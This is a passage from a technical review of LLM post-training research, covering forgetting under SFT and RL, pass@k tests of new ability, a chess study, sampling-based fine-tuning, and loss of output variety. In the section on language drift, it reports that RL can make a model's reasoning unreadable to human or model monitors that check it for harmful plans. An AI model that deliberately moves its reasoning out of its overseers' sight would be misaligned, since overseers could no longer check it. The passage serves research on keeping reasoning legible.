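For a fuller comparison, they tried many settings for each method and chose the one with the largest gain minus drop. They also added a task based on US bar exam questions and measured the drop across nine kinds of ability.

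| Model and task | SFT: gain / drop | SDFT: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 26.5 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, tool use | 7.6 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, bar exam | 19.9 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 3.0 |

SDFT and SFT had similar results on science and tool use. On the bar exam, SDFT learned more and forgot less at both model sizes. If a developer accepts a drop of up to 3 points, the 7-billion-parameter model can gain 18.5 points on the bar exam with SDFT but only 7.3 with SFT.

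SDFT was also less sensitive to poor settings. On all three tasks, it had a wider range of learning rates between mild and severe forgetting than SFT did, and when forgetting did become severe, SDFT lost less, especially on tool use and the bar exam. But choosing its settings by new-task accuracy alone could still reduce old ability by several points for almost no extra gain on the new task. SDFT also took about 1.9 times as much computation to train as SFT, because the student has to generate its responses.

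Tuning SFT has a drawback too, since a developer must test the model's old abilities to know which settings are safe. Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign of forgetting in the training loss or in how far the parameters had moved. But three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, led them to the same settings as all nine tests.

### How much of the earlier case remains

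The reruns refute the claim that SFT on outside text must cause severe forgetting. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned from such text and lost little or nothing on several tasks. Training a model on its own text doesn't guarantee that it will keep its earlier abilities. In InstructGPT, RL, which trains on the model's own text, lowered scores on several standard tests more than SFT did.

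RL may still have an advantage of its own. When Joshi and colleagues reran Chen and colleagues' experiments, they searched for SFT settings that preserved old abilities but used a single GRPO configuration for each model and task. This favoured SFT, yet GRPO still retained more in the 1-billion-parameter model. In their full search over settings, they compared SFT with SDFT, not with RL.

The learning rate also doesn't fully explain Shenfeld and colleagues' 2025 results. They tried SFT at rates from $1\times10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ and RL at rates from $1\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, so the ranges overlapped. Their search included the rate and batch size that worked well for Joshi and colleagues on tool use, although with a smaller model. Joshi and colleagues report difficulty reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting in the later SDFT paper, even when they chose settings only for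 the new task, and they don't know why. The SDFT researchers clarified their learning rate and the direction of KL in their loss, but this did not resolve the discrepancy.

In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, the source of the text determined only the context in which the student made each prediction, while the target always came from the same teacher. In SFT and RL, the source also determines which next tokens the model learns to produce. Shenfeld and colleagues' account depends on those targets being close to what the model already does, so a test that holds the teacher constant can't refute it. The experiments do show that letting the student write the context is not enough to prevent forgetting.

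This distinction may also explain why SDFT tolerated high learning rates better than SFT, while the student's own text gave no such protection in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments. SDFT's teacher starts as a copy of the student and changes slowly along with it, whereas Piskorz and colleagues used a larger, separately trained model as the teacher. Having a teacher that stays close to the student may be what protects the student, regardless of which model writes the text. Running SDFT on text written by the prompted teacher would test this.

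The KL account of forgetting could also be right even though the source of the training text matters less than the 2025 studies suggested. A low learning rate may reduce forgetting because it keeps the model close to its starting point, as on-policy RL does. Joshi and colleagues tracked changes in the parameters, which Shenfeld and colleagues had already found to predict forgetting poorly, but did not report KL on the new task. If their gentle and harsh SFT runs had similar KL, that would be strong evidence against the account.

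None of these studies trained a language model with more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the training runs covered one narrow task. Commercial post-training covers many tasks at once, so it may constantly refresh abilities that a narrow run would damage. A direct test of whether it matters in RL that the model writes its own training text would compare GRPO with SFT on outside text in a larger model, tune both with equal effort, and measure KL on the new task in every run.

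## Experiments on skill: new ability or more reliable use of old ability

It is harder to measure what a model gains from training than what it forgets. A higher score may mean that the model can solve problems it could never solve before, or that it reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Theory suggests that RL mostly improves reliability, since a reward can strengthen an answer only after the model has produced it.

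### Counting tries with pass@k

Researchers try to separate the two cases with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice, researchers usually sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

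$$\text{pass@}k\approx1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. The table gives the average pass@k over the two problems.

| Tries (k) | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The RL model is far better with one try, but the base model is ahead from 14 tries onwards. The RL model is therefore the better choice for a user who asks once, and the base model is better for a user who can generate 64 answers and check them automatically.

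If RL taught a model to solve new kinds of problem, its pass@k should stay above the base model's even when $k$ is large. If RL only made existing successes more frequent, the two models' pass@k should converge as $k$ grows, and if RL also eliminated some rare successes, the base model's should end up higher.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL models solved more problems when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about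 9% ahead of its RL version at $k=128$. On another test, one RL model started almost 30% ahead of its base model but fell behind as $k$ increased.

A model that makes enough attempts can also guess a numerical answer without solving the problem. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of its 25. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is very unlikely because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

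On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the RL model could solve. For two of these problems, Yue and colleagues measured the probability that the base model assigned to the RL model's answers. It was about the same as the probability of the base model's own more typical answers, which suggests that RL had selected from what the base model already wrote. Two problems are too few to support the broader claim that all the RL model's reasoning was already present in the base model.

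The model lost more of its rare successes as training went on. In one run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly, but adding a weak KL penalty made pass@128 much worse. Making the RL model's output as random as the base model's recovered only part of the difference.

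By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a pass@k well above its base model's at every $k$. This fits the theory, since demonstrations can include solutions the base model wouldn't find itself.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's reasoning capacity sets the limit for current RL methods. How much this limit matters depends on how many tries a model can take and still count as able to solve a problem. A base model that solves a problem on 0.1% of tries has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries (pass@1,024). If RL raises the success rate per try to 90%, pass@1,024 rises only from 64% to nearly 100%, although for most users the model has gained a new ability. The base models also received no worked examples in their prompts and often gave badly formatted answers, so some of RL's advantage on a single try probably came from learning the format.

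### Combining old skills

Researchers can also test for new ability by building tasks in which they control what the model already knows. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, defined a skill as predicting what a function does to a string of characters. Their model first learned functions such as $f$ and $g$ separately. RL then taught it to predict $g(f(x))$, including combinations it hadn't seen in training, and it also improved on longer chains of functions than it had trained on. The improvement carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

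*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a case where RL failed to teach a model to combine skills it already had. The tasks were algebra problems over a finite field, chained so that each part used the result of the one before. After SFT that included some two-part chains, RL greatly improved the model on chains of three to five parts. When the SFT data had no chains, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

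The difference may depend on whether the model ever earns a reward. Suppose a model handles each link of a chain correctly 20% of the time. It completes a two-link chain in 4% of tries, and a group of eight answers has a 28% chance of containing a success. With five links, it succeeds in 0.03% of tries, and only about one group in 400 contains a success. Yuan and colleagues tested longer chains than those used in RL, whereas *Select and Improve* started RL on chains of three or more. The two studies also used different models and skills, so this explanation is a conjecture.

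*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on tasks that combine skills also improved the individual skills, but RL on the individual skills was not always enough for a model to do the combined tasks.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, respond most directly to Yue and colleagues' test. They pretrained a small model on simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had seen and could check every step it wrote. After RL with a reward only for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more tries. Rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own correct answers, improved the model at first, but the gains then levelled off. Both methods used the model's own text, so the source of the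 text can't explain why RL improved the model more.

These results make it hard to defend the claim that RL can never go beyond the base model. But they come from artificial tasks designed to be solved by combining known steps in a new way. Real mathematics problems may need a fact or method that the model lacks and can't get by combining its existing skills.

RL can also give different results within a single study. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), Sun and colleagues (2025) report sudden learning on some problems and complete failure on others. Sparse rewards could produce both outcomes, since a model learns nothing from a problem until it first succeeds and can then improve quickly.

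### A chess study with every move in view

Shen and colleagues used chess to study how RL affects individual choices, because a program can list every legal move and check which one is best. In ordinary text, nobody can list all the reasonable next steps or search all the pretraining data for a particular method.

The study followed the usual stages of training:

1. **Pretraining.** Ten models, with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, learned to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. Four tokens described each move, from a vocabulary of only 81.
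2. **SFT.** The models learned to write out several possible continuations of a game and then choose one. A pretrained model supplied the continuations, and a chess engine could pick the best.
3. **RL.** The models practised on chess puzzles with GRPO. A puzzle earned a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution.

Shen and colleagues ran RL on four of the sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They tested the models on 1,480 puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with no position repeated from the training data. They left the hardest level out of the pass@k results because the models rarely solved it.

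RL raised accuracy on a single try in every run. Pass@16 rose sharply at first in the smallest model, but it stayed nearly flat in the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly. In the larger models, extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL with the same amount of compute. These results agree with those of Yue and colleagues, and lucky guesses are much less likely here because the model has to find every move.

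How well RL worked also depended on pretraining. Models that predicted human games better scored higher after the same amount of RL, and after long RL, ranking the models by prediction quality gave almost the same order as ranking them by score (an absolute rank correlation of 0.99). Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. RL was a poor substitute for pretraining when the model was weak, but it became more worthwhile once the model was strong. For the smallest model, the best split gave RL 5% of a small training budget and 32% of a large one.

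### What happened to the moves

To see how RL changed the choice of moves, Shen and colleagues took a 50-million-parameter model and averaged its move probabilities over 128 samples of its reasoning for each puzzle. They first tested whether RL had simply sharpened the model's preferences after SFT. If it had, the probability of move $a$ in position $s$ would follow

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha}$$

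With $\alpha=2$, for example, a move that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. This kind of sharpening never changes how the moves rank by probability. After 750 steps of RL, the best-fitting single value of $\alpha$ was 1.35, but by one measure it accounted for only 17% of the change in the model's choices.

The rest of the change depended on how hard the puzzle was:

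- On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three already, and RL made it more probable.
- On harder puzzles, RL more often lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%.
- Also on harder puzzles, RL more often strengthened the model's favourite wrong move, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many moves but left the correct one low. RL then made the correct move the most likely, although another wrong move still had substantial probability.

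RL never directly rewards a wrong move, and the test puzzles were not used in RL, so these errors probably spread from habits that had been rewarded in other positions. This is a concrete case of the two-problem example, in which one problem becomes easy and the other impossible. Shen and colleagues suggest that such mixed changes explain why RL raised accuracy on a single try without raising pass@16 much.

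The rescued moves rule out the simplest version of the sharpening account, in which RL only makes likely moves more likely. They don't refute Yue and colleagues, because "below 5%" covers a wide range. A move with a probability of 5% would turn up at least once in 16 tries 56% of the time, so pass@16 might already count it as within reach, but a move with a probability of 0.1% would turn up less than 2% of the time.

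RL improved the written reasoning by adding more alternatives and better moves, but the reasoning did not extend further ahead. Even after 1,000 steps, the 50-million-parameter model's reasoning rarely contained a full four-move solution.

Shen and colleagues repeated the pretraining comparison with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. Better pretraining again predicted a higher score after RL and faster improvement. They did not repeat the analysis of individual choices, so the pattern of rescued and reinforced moves comes from one small chess model. Chess also requires no general knowledge and has far fewer possible next steps than ordinary language.

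### The same SFT loss on different text

A separate dispute concerns how well a skill carries over to new situations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), an early and influential comparison, found that SFT tends to make a model memorise its training examples, while RL can help it in situations beyond those it trained on. But ordinary SFT and RL differ in both the loss and the training text. Two methods from 2026 keep the SFT loss and bring the text closer to the model's own.

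One of them is on-policy SFT, from *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*. It starts from GRPO with a reward for short correct answers:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }y\text{ is correct and }|y|\le\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is the maximum length. The method then drops the KL penalty and the scaling of rewards within each group. What is left is SFT on the current model's own answers, keeping only those that are both correct and short.

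Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in this way cut its average answer from 10,178 tokens to 2,186. Its accuracy over five mathematics tests went from 59.0% to 59.9%, and its success rate over several tries went from 73.5% to 73.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model's answers became 70% shorter, and its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The training therefore let the models use their existing ability with fewer tokens, as intended, but did not add new ability.

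Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, use the same loss to teach new skills. Their method takes an expert's answer and turns it into one that the model might have written itself:

1. The model sees the question and the expert's answer, and writes a first draft in its own words.
2. The software cuts the draft at a random point, and the model writes a new ending, again with the expert's answer in view.
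3. The software accepts or rejects the new version, depending mostly on how probable the model would find each version without the expert's answer.
4. The process repeats, building up the full answer in blocks, and ordinary SFT then trains the model on the result.

If $y$ is the current draft and $y'$ the new one, the software accepts $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(y')\,\kappa(y\mid y')}{p(y)\,\kappa(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$

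Here $p$ is the model's probability without the expert's answer, and $\kappa$ is the probability of proposing one draft from the other given that answer. The second factor corrects for drafts that the procedure proposes unusually often. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample from directly. In theory, each step either brings the drafts closer to the model's own distribution or leaves the distance unchanged. With enough steps, the drafts would follow the filtered model, the starting model restricted to correct answers. Rejection sampling has the same target but can't reach it on a problem the model can't solve alone.

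The next table gives accuracy on the new task and then average accuracy on older abilities, in percent. Self-distillation here means the method called SDFT in the forgetting experiments.

| Training | Chemistry: new / old | Mathematics: new / old | Medicine: new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 / about 60 | 31.5 / 42.2 | 35.3 / about 60 |
| SFT on expert answers | 61.8 / 52.0 | 24.3 / 38.9 | 44.8 / 35.3 |
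| SFT on simple rewrites | 61.3 / 55.8 | – | 45.7 / 51.2 |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 / 56.8 | 26.7 / 40.4 | 46.6 / 50.1 |
| GRPO | – | 45.7 / 41.4 | – |
| SFT on sampled answers | 66.0 / 58.6 | 49.5 / 42.0 | 45.8 / 51.6 |

Training on expert solutions made the model worse at mathematics, while training on the sampled versions, with the same problems and loss, made it much better. Running GRPO afterwards raised accuracy further, to 54.5%. The model also improved on other mathematics tests, where ordinary SFT had lowered its scores. In medicine, the model learned slightly more with self-distillation, but a simple rewrite worked about as well as the full procedure, and the model lost a good deal of its old ability with every method.

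Karan and colleagues found that training a Qwen model on answers sampled to suit an Olmo model worked much worse than all the other methods, so the answers weren't just better explanations that would help any model. In chemistry, more rounds of sampling made the text more like the model's own and tended to raise accuracy after training.

The comparison with RL is less reliable because Karan and colleagues searched over several settings for SFT but used default settings for the RL runs. The mathematics results also lack a simple rewrite for comparison. The rewriting prompt asks the model to include its thinking, so some of the gain over the expert solutions may come from fuller reasoning. The method also requires a lot of compute. By the paper's formula, preparing an answer of the maximum length takes more than 100,000 generated tokens, although the developer only has to do this once.

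The method also appears to add ability by Yue and colleagues' measure. After training on sampled chemistry answers, an Olmo model scored higher than its starting version at every number of tries tested. Some problems that the original never solved in any sample were solved by the trained model up to 67% of the time. GPT-5 supplied the information by writing expert answers, but the wording of the sampled answers was close to the Olmo model's own. A developer can therefore supply a missing solution without making the model copy an outsider's style.

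### Loss or data

These experiments are evidence against the idea that the SFT loss itself causes memorisation. How much a model memorises seems to depend a lot on whether the examples are close to what it would write. In Piskorz and colleagues' distillation experiments, too, student models that wrote most of their own training text did better on harder variants of the task.

The data doesn't fully explain these results. Yuan and colleagues' next-token training failed where RL succeeded, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' rejection fine-tuning levelled off while RL kept improving. Unlike both methods, RL keeps collecting new answers as the model improves and also uses wrong ones, and these differences could matter. On-policy SFT collects new answers too, but it has been most useful for shortening solutions the model could already find. None of these studies tests the effects of fresh text and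 wrong answers separately while a model learns something it could not do before.

### Reasoning that drifts away from human language

A reward for the final answer leaves the model free to reach it in any words that work. R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study how far this can go. They define language drift as the forward KL from human language to the model:

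$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Each response includes the written reasoning and the answer. Drift is large when the model gives very low probability to something a person might write.

They first prove that RL with a reward for correct answers permits unlimited drift. Their example is a model that always gives the right answer, but only after the reasoning a person would be least likely to write. Mixing this model into the starting model in growing proportions never lowers the expected reward, so every mixture counts as an acceptable step of RL. But ordinary human reasoning becomes less and less probable, and the drift grows without limit.

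SFT doesn't allow this, because its loss covers the reasoning as well as the answer. If the model gave almost no probability to reasoning that might appear in the examples, the loss would rise. Sullivan and Koller prove that, as long as the loss never exceeds its starting value, drift stays below a finite limit that depends on the examples and the starting model. SFT will still teach strange reasoning if the examples contain it, and a particular SFT run can drift more than a particular RL run.

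The first proof shows only what the reward allows, because it counts any sequence of models as RL if the expected reward never falls. Real training takes small steps from the starting model and usually stays fairly close to it. The proof also leaves out the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula for the penalised optimum implies that drift at that optimum can exceed the starting model's by at most $1/\beta$ nats per response. This limit is 2 nats at $\beta=0.5$, but at the value of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1 it is 1,000 nats, which hardly restricts drift.

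Under a third theorem, any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The theorem supports a much weaker claim, because its measure of drift includes the answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model copies their reasoning exactly but makes only one mistake in a million. Its drift is about 1.06 nats, all because it is right more often than people are. If it never makes a mistake, its drift is infinite, even though its reasoning still matches theirs exactly. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come from the answers alone, but reply that on problems people find hard, correct answers after human-like but wrong reasoning would mean that the words had changed meaning.

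### Drift on unfamiliar tasks

RL allows drift but doesn't make it inevitable, so Sullivan and Koller also asked when it happens. Liu and colleagues (2025) had found that RL can produce new behaviour on tasks unfamiliar to the model. Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that new ways of writing appear as a side effect of the search for new behaviour, and that little drift occurs when the base model can already do the task.

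Researchers trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, five times with RL and five times with SFT. To measure drift, they showed three other small models part of a trained model's reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess its answer. If the other models can follow the reasoning, they should guess correctly more often as they see more of it.

The base models tended to answer a question and then invent new questions, while the scorer counted the last answer. The table therefore gives both the share of problems where the first answer was correct and the share where the last answer was correct. A negative number in the final column means that readers followed the RL model's reasoning less well than the SFT model's.

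| Model | Before: first / last answer | After RL | After SFT | Readability, RL minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6% / 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2% / 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41% / 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Before RL, Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer. Its reasoning was as readable after RL as after SFT. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at first, and their reasoning became harder to follow after RL. In one example, the Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy gave almost the same results.

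The pattern fits the hypothesis, but only one of the three models already knew the task, and that model also came from a different family and scored far higher. The Llama and Gemma models still got most problems wrong after RL, so their reasoning could have been hard to follow because it was muddled rather than because they used language in a new way. The SFT models learned from conventional written solutions, the kind of text the readers could most easily predict.

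Sullivan and Koller also had separately trained copies of each model read one another's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained with RL understood each other less well than copies trained with SFT, even though the RL copies started from the same base model and practised on the same problems. Each RL run seems to have changed the model's reasoning in a different way. So developers who rely on a second model to check reasoning for signs of harmful plans can't assume that a closely related model will understand it.

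## Measurements on released models: prediction, variety, confidence and weights

Researchers study companies' post-training by giving the same test to a published base model and its finished version. Any difference in the results arose during post-training, but that includes several stages and datasets, and the test can't show which of them caused the difference. If the developer has released checkpoints from between the stages, researchers can test those to narrow down the cause.

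### Worse at predicting documents

A base model learns to predict any document, while an assistant learns to write one kind of text well. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, made the first full case that these abilities conflict. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

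A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Researchers compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with three sets of post-trained models: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 (also built on Llama 2) and an OLMo assistant. The test text came from nine collections, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent news and conversations with assistants. The post-trained models had consistently higher perplexity, even on the conversations, which resemble the text these models had learned to write.

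Li and colleagues tested whether post-trained models could still predict text as well as base models but had merely stopped doing so. They trained both kinds of model further on text from the test collections, and the post-trained models still predicted it less well, though longer retraining might have closed the gap. Llama 2 Chat also did worse in a game that depends only on how a model ranks the possible next tokens, so exaggerated probabilities can't fully explain the gap.

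When a post-trained model continued its own answers, it gave the token it ranked most likely an average probability of nearly 0.9. Base models averaged well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. The post-trained model was much less confident on human text than on its own, so post-training hadn't made it confident about everything.

### Repeated passages and the need to predict oneself

Li and colleagues then collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts, adjusting the sampling so that base and post-trained models used a similar variety of word sequences overall. Even so, the most common 10-gram (a run of ten words or word pieces) appeared on average in 60% of a post-trained model's answers to a prompt, and about a quarter of the answers shared a run of 25.

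Small differences in confidence have a large effect over a ten-token passage. A model that reached the start of the passage would complete it 35% of the time if each token had a probability of 0.9, but only 3% of the time if each had a probability of 0.7.

Many of these passages recurred in the same order, with different text between them. When asked to compare Python and JavaScript, the post-trained model built nearly all its answers around the same sequence of sentences. Li and colleagues call the fixed passages anchor spans and suggest that they work as an outline. In the paper's examples, the base model's answers have no such outline.

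They also looked for signs of the outline inside the network by training linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. The probes used activity from the 28th of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. They were more accurate for the post-trained model on its own text than for the base model on its own. This could mean that the post-trained model plans ahead, but its text is also easier to predict, which would help the probes even without planning. The base model's activity predicted the post-trained model's text better than the post-trained model's activity predicted the base model's text. This fits the idea that post-training concentrates a model on part of what it could already write.

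Their general argument is that an agent has to be able to predict itself. A model that begins an answer with "there are three reasons" needs to be able to count on its later steps to supply them. In the language of RL, let $s'$ be the situation after the next step and $R(s')$ its value. An agent that controls the next step can obtain the best available value, while one whose steps are partly random gets only an average:

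$$\sum_{s'}P(s')\,R(s')\;\le\;\max_{s'}R(s')$$

A good predictor of documents, by contrast, has to keep some probability on every continuation a person might write. Li and colleagues conclude that a model of fixed capacity must trade one ability against the other.

These models measurably lost predictive ability, but the argument doesn't prove that the loss was unavoidable. A chat template marks where the model should act as an assistant, and the probabilities after that template are separate from those in the middle of a news article. A network with enough capacity could in principle give predictable responses after the template and still spread probability over many possible continuations of the article. OpenAI recovered most of InstructGPT's lost test scores by mixing pretraining documents into RL, which suggests that developers can avoid much of the damage.

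### Newer models and human choices

*BehaviorBox* (2025) found that perplexity rose by more than 4 from Llama-7B to its chat version and by nearly 3 from OLMo-7B to its DPO version. The post-trained models predicted conversational phrases and common expressions better than their base models did, but the Llama base model was better at predicting text such as source attributions and archive formatting. Part of the change is therefore a shift towards conversational language rather than a general decline.

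*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) tested newer models on short stories from *The New Yorker*. For each sentence, Sui divided the model's average loss on the words of the story's author by its loss on a continuation it wrote itself. A ratio of 2 means the author's text was twice as surprising to the model as its own.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
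|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | – |

The ratio rose in most families, but not in Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Small. It is weaker evidence of poor prediction than perplexity. If a model's loss on the author's text stays at 3 nats per token while its loss on its own text falls from 1.4 to 0.9, the ratio rises from 2.1 to 3.3, even though the model predicts the author's text as well as before.

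Two larger studies measured how well models predict what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. In one experiment, people decided whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to a participant's actual response.

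Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The gaps were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. But the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

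Greater confidence doesn't fully explain the gap, because the models' top predictions were also right less often after post-training, which a change in confidence alone would not cause. What a model loses depends on what its post-training aims at, and post-training can also improve prediction. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the collection, predicted behaviour in new experiments better than it did before fine-tuning, by 0.28 standard deviations.

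*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from games. The study compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. The base model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The base model kept a lead of about five to one when both models received the same plain prompt, and again when both received the chat template, so prompt format didn't cause the lead.

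In games with only one round, the post-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as the base models, and in choices between lotteries about twice as often. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to post-training moving predictions towards what a sensible player ought to do. People come fairly close to this in a simple, isolated choice, but after several rounds they retaliate, return favours and respond to the other player's reputation. The counts don't show how large the differences were, but a general loss of predictive ability would not easily explain the reversal.

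### Where the variety goes

If post-trained models repeat passages from answer to answer, users may see fewer different ideas. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF reduced variety, both among answers to one prompt and between answers to different prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found the outputs of post-trained models to be very similar across many families and sizes, so switching to another company's model may not restore the variety. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models from ten families tended to agree on what to do even in situations that divided people.

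*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* traces the loss of variety through the three versions of Olmo 3, using 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. It measures how far apart the answers are in meaning and reports each stage's effect as a share of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
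| Without long reasoning | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL directly from the base model | – | – | – | 93% |

The largest drop in variety came from SFT on text by two other models. The version without long reasoning started from that checkpoint and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The same SFT objective can therefore reduce or increase variety, depending on the text. Turning off the written reasoning in the reasoning model did not restore the lost variety.

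RL had little effect on variety on average, but this doesn't rule it out as a cause of lost variety. The models that went straight to RL also learned much less. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on a single try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the reasoning model, so they still gave many varied wrong answers. In the version without long reasoning, RL removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K in a single stage. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked RL runs and found fewer distinct answers even to problems the model hadn't solved. The model had no correct answer to settle on in those cases, so the narrowing must have spread from other problems.

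Some of the loss of variety is an improvement, because a model that stops making varied mistakes gives more uniform answers. When only correct answers were compared, less than 10% of Olmo 3's loss remained on one programming test, 57–64% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. For short stories, the effective number of distinct versions among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judge model preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. Post-training therefore helps a user who reads one story but gives much less variety to someone who asks for 16 in search of ideas.

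Uniform answers also make repeated sampling less useful, as the pass@k curves showed. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but the reasoning model's by only 0.4.

### A preference for familiar wording

Preference data could reduce variety in another way. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a typicality bias, which Sui summarises as a preference for predictable patterns that models learn from people's ratings. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty shows what such a bias would do. Suppose raters add a bonus of $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which is larger for answers the starting model already finds likely. The optimum becomes

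$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In the earlier four-answer example, the correct answers A, B and C made up 75%, 22.5% and 2.5% of the total probability of the correct answers. Without the bonus, the optimum keeps those proportions. With $\alpha=\beta$, they become 91.6%, 8.2% and 0.1%. This narrowing comes from the raters and would occur even with perfect optimisation.

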